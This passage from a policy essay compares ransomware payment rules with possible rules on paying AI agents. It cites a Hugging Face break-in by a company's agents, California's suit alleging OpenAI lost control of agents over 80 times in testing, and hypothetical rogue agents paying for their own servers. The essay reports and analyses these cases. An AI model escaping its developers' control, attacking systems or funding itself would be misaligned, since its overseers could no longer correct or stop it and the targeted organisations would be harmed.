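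Resistance would also be less public. Opponents of ransom bans can easily explain their objections, because anyone can picture a hospital without its records. With an agent rule, firms would mostly object to definitions, in consultation letters that few people read. Adding the words "actual knowledge" to a draft could exempt most sellers, and no one would have to argue publicly for the right to trade with rogue agents.

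### What an incident changes

Politicians responded quickly to the Hugging Face break-in, but they targeted the companies that build agents. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Warner cited the break-in when he introduced his bill in July. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that it misled the public and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, which in California law means harm to a whole community. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

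California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total only $200,000 for each defendant, so the orders and the profits would matter much more. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

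Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced her criminal investigation two days later. It is closer to the subject of payments because it concerns agents inside banks. Mayes said she was looking at whether companies were breaking state law on an ongoing basis, and that her office had been in contact with Arizona banks, according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). She might not bring charges. Neither state appears to have proposed any limit on paying agents or accepting payments from them.

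A federal draft bill linked to the AI company Anthropic takes the same approach. It would let courts halt AI models for 45 days and sets thresholds for computing use and revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

Governments turned their attention to ransomware victims because the police could not reach the gangs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, belonged to a company in San Francisco, which a prosecutor can sue. As long as an incident can be traced to a developer like that, politicians can focus on developers and have little need to regulate everyone who might pay the agent. Demand for a payment rule would probably grow only after an incident in which nobody could find the owner, or in which the agent had paid for its own servers. No such case appears to be public.

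California also had strong economic reasons to be lenient. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a lawsuit needs only one official to act, while a law on payments would need a majority of legislators, many of whom would hear from the affected firms.

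An attack on a hospital or power grid could change the politics faster than the Hugging Face case did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned the country to prepare for a possible AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. Even then, experience with ransomware suggests that a strict payment rule would not follow quickly.

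### How ransomware rules shrank

After major ransomware attacks, governments have tended to announce strong measures and then adopt weaker ones, slowly:

| Country | Major attack | What ministers or officials considered | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A ban, and later a ban with waivers | No federal ban, and a reporting rule still not in force |
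| Australia | Optus and Medibank, late 2022 | A ban on paying ransoms | Payment reports since May 2025, and no ban |
| Britain | Synnovis, June 2024 | A targeted ban, an approval step and reports | A targeted ban and reports announced but not yet law, with no mention of the approval step |

Australia began requiring reports 32 months after the Optus attack. More than five years after the Colonial Pipeline attack, American companies still do not have to report under the law Congress passed the year after the attack. Britain has been preparing its ban for almost two years.

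Governments mostly kept the measures that put the least burden on those they covered. Public bodies gave up little under a ban because many already refused to pay, and a payment report costs an Australian business a few hundred dollars. The British announcement did not mention the approval step, which would have made victims wait during a crisis. A ban on all payments, which could have ruined some businesses, never made it into a draft law in Australia.

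Some measures came quickly after the Colonial Pipeline attack. North Carolina banned ransom payments by its public bodies within months, and the Treasury sanctioned the exchange SUEX four months after the attack. The state's law covered only organisations it already controlled, and the Treasury used a power it already had.

If agent rules followed this pattern, the first rule would probably cover banks, exchanges and large payment firms, which already identify their customers. It would miss the private wallets that a rogue agent would be most likely to use. A reporting requirement could survive, as it has for ransomware, if it applied to firms such as computing companies. A requirement for official approval of each payment is unlikely even to appear in a draft rule.

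The pattern is only a rough guide, because it rests on three countries and one crime, and Parliament could still change the British plan. Governments also had a good reason for some of the delay, because many victims could not yet recover without paying. That reason does not apply to AI agents, since nobody needs backups to refuse one. But there is no common system for verifying agents yet. A law that required verification before such a system existed would stop lawful agents along with rogue ones, so firms could fairly ask for more time.

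Delay could have a worse effect with agents than it did with ransomware. While governments debated ransom bans, victims became less willing to pay, so a ban would probably have hurt fewer people. Agents' trade is likely to grow during the debate, and more firms will come to depend on it. Resistance to a narrow rule is therefore probably weaker now than it will be in a few years. Demand for one is probably weaker now too, because no agent is known to have supported itself with its own income.
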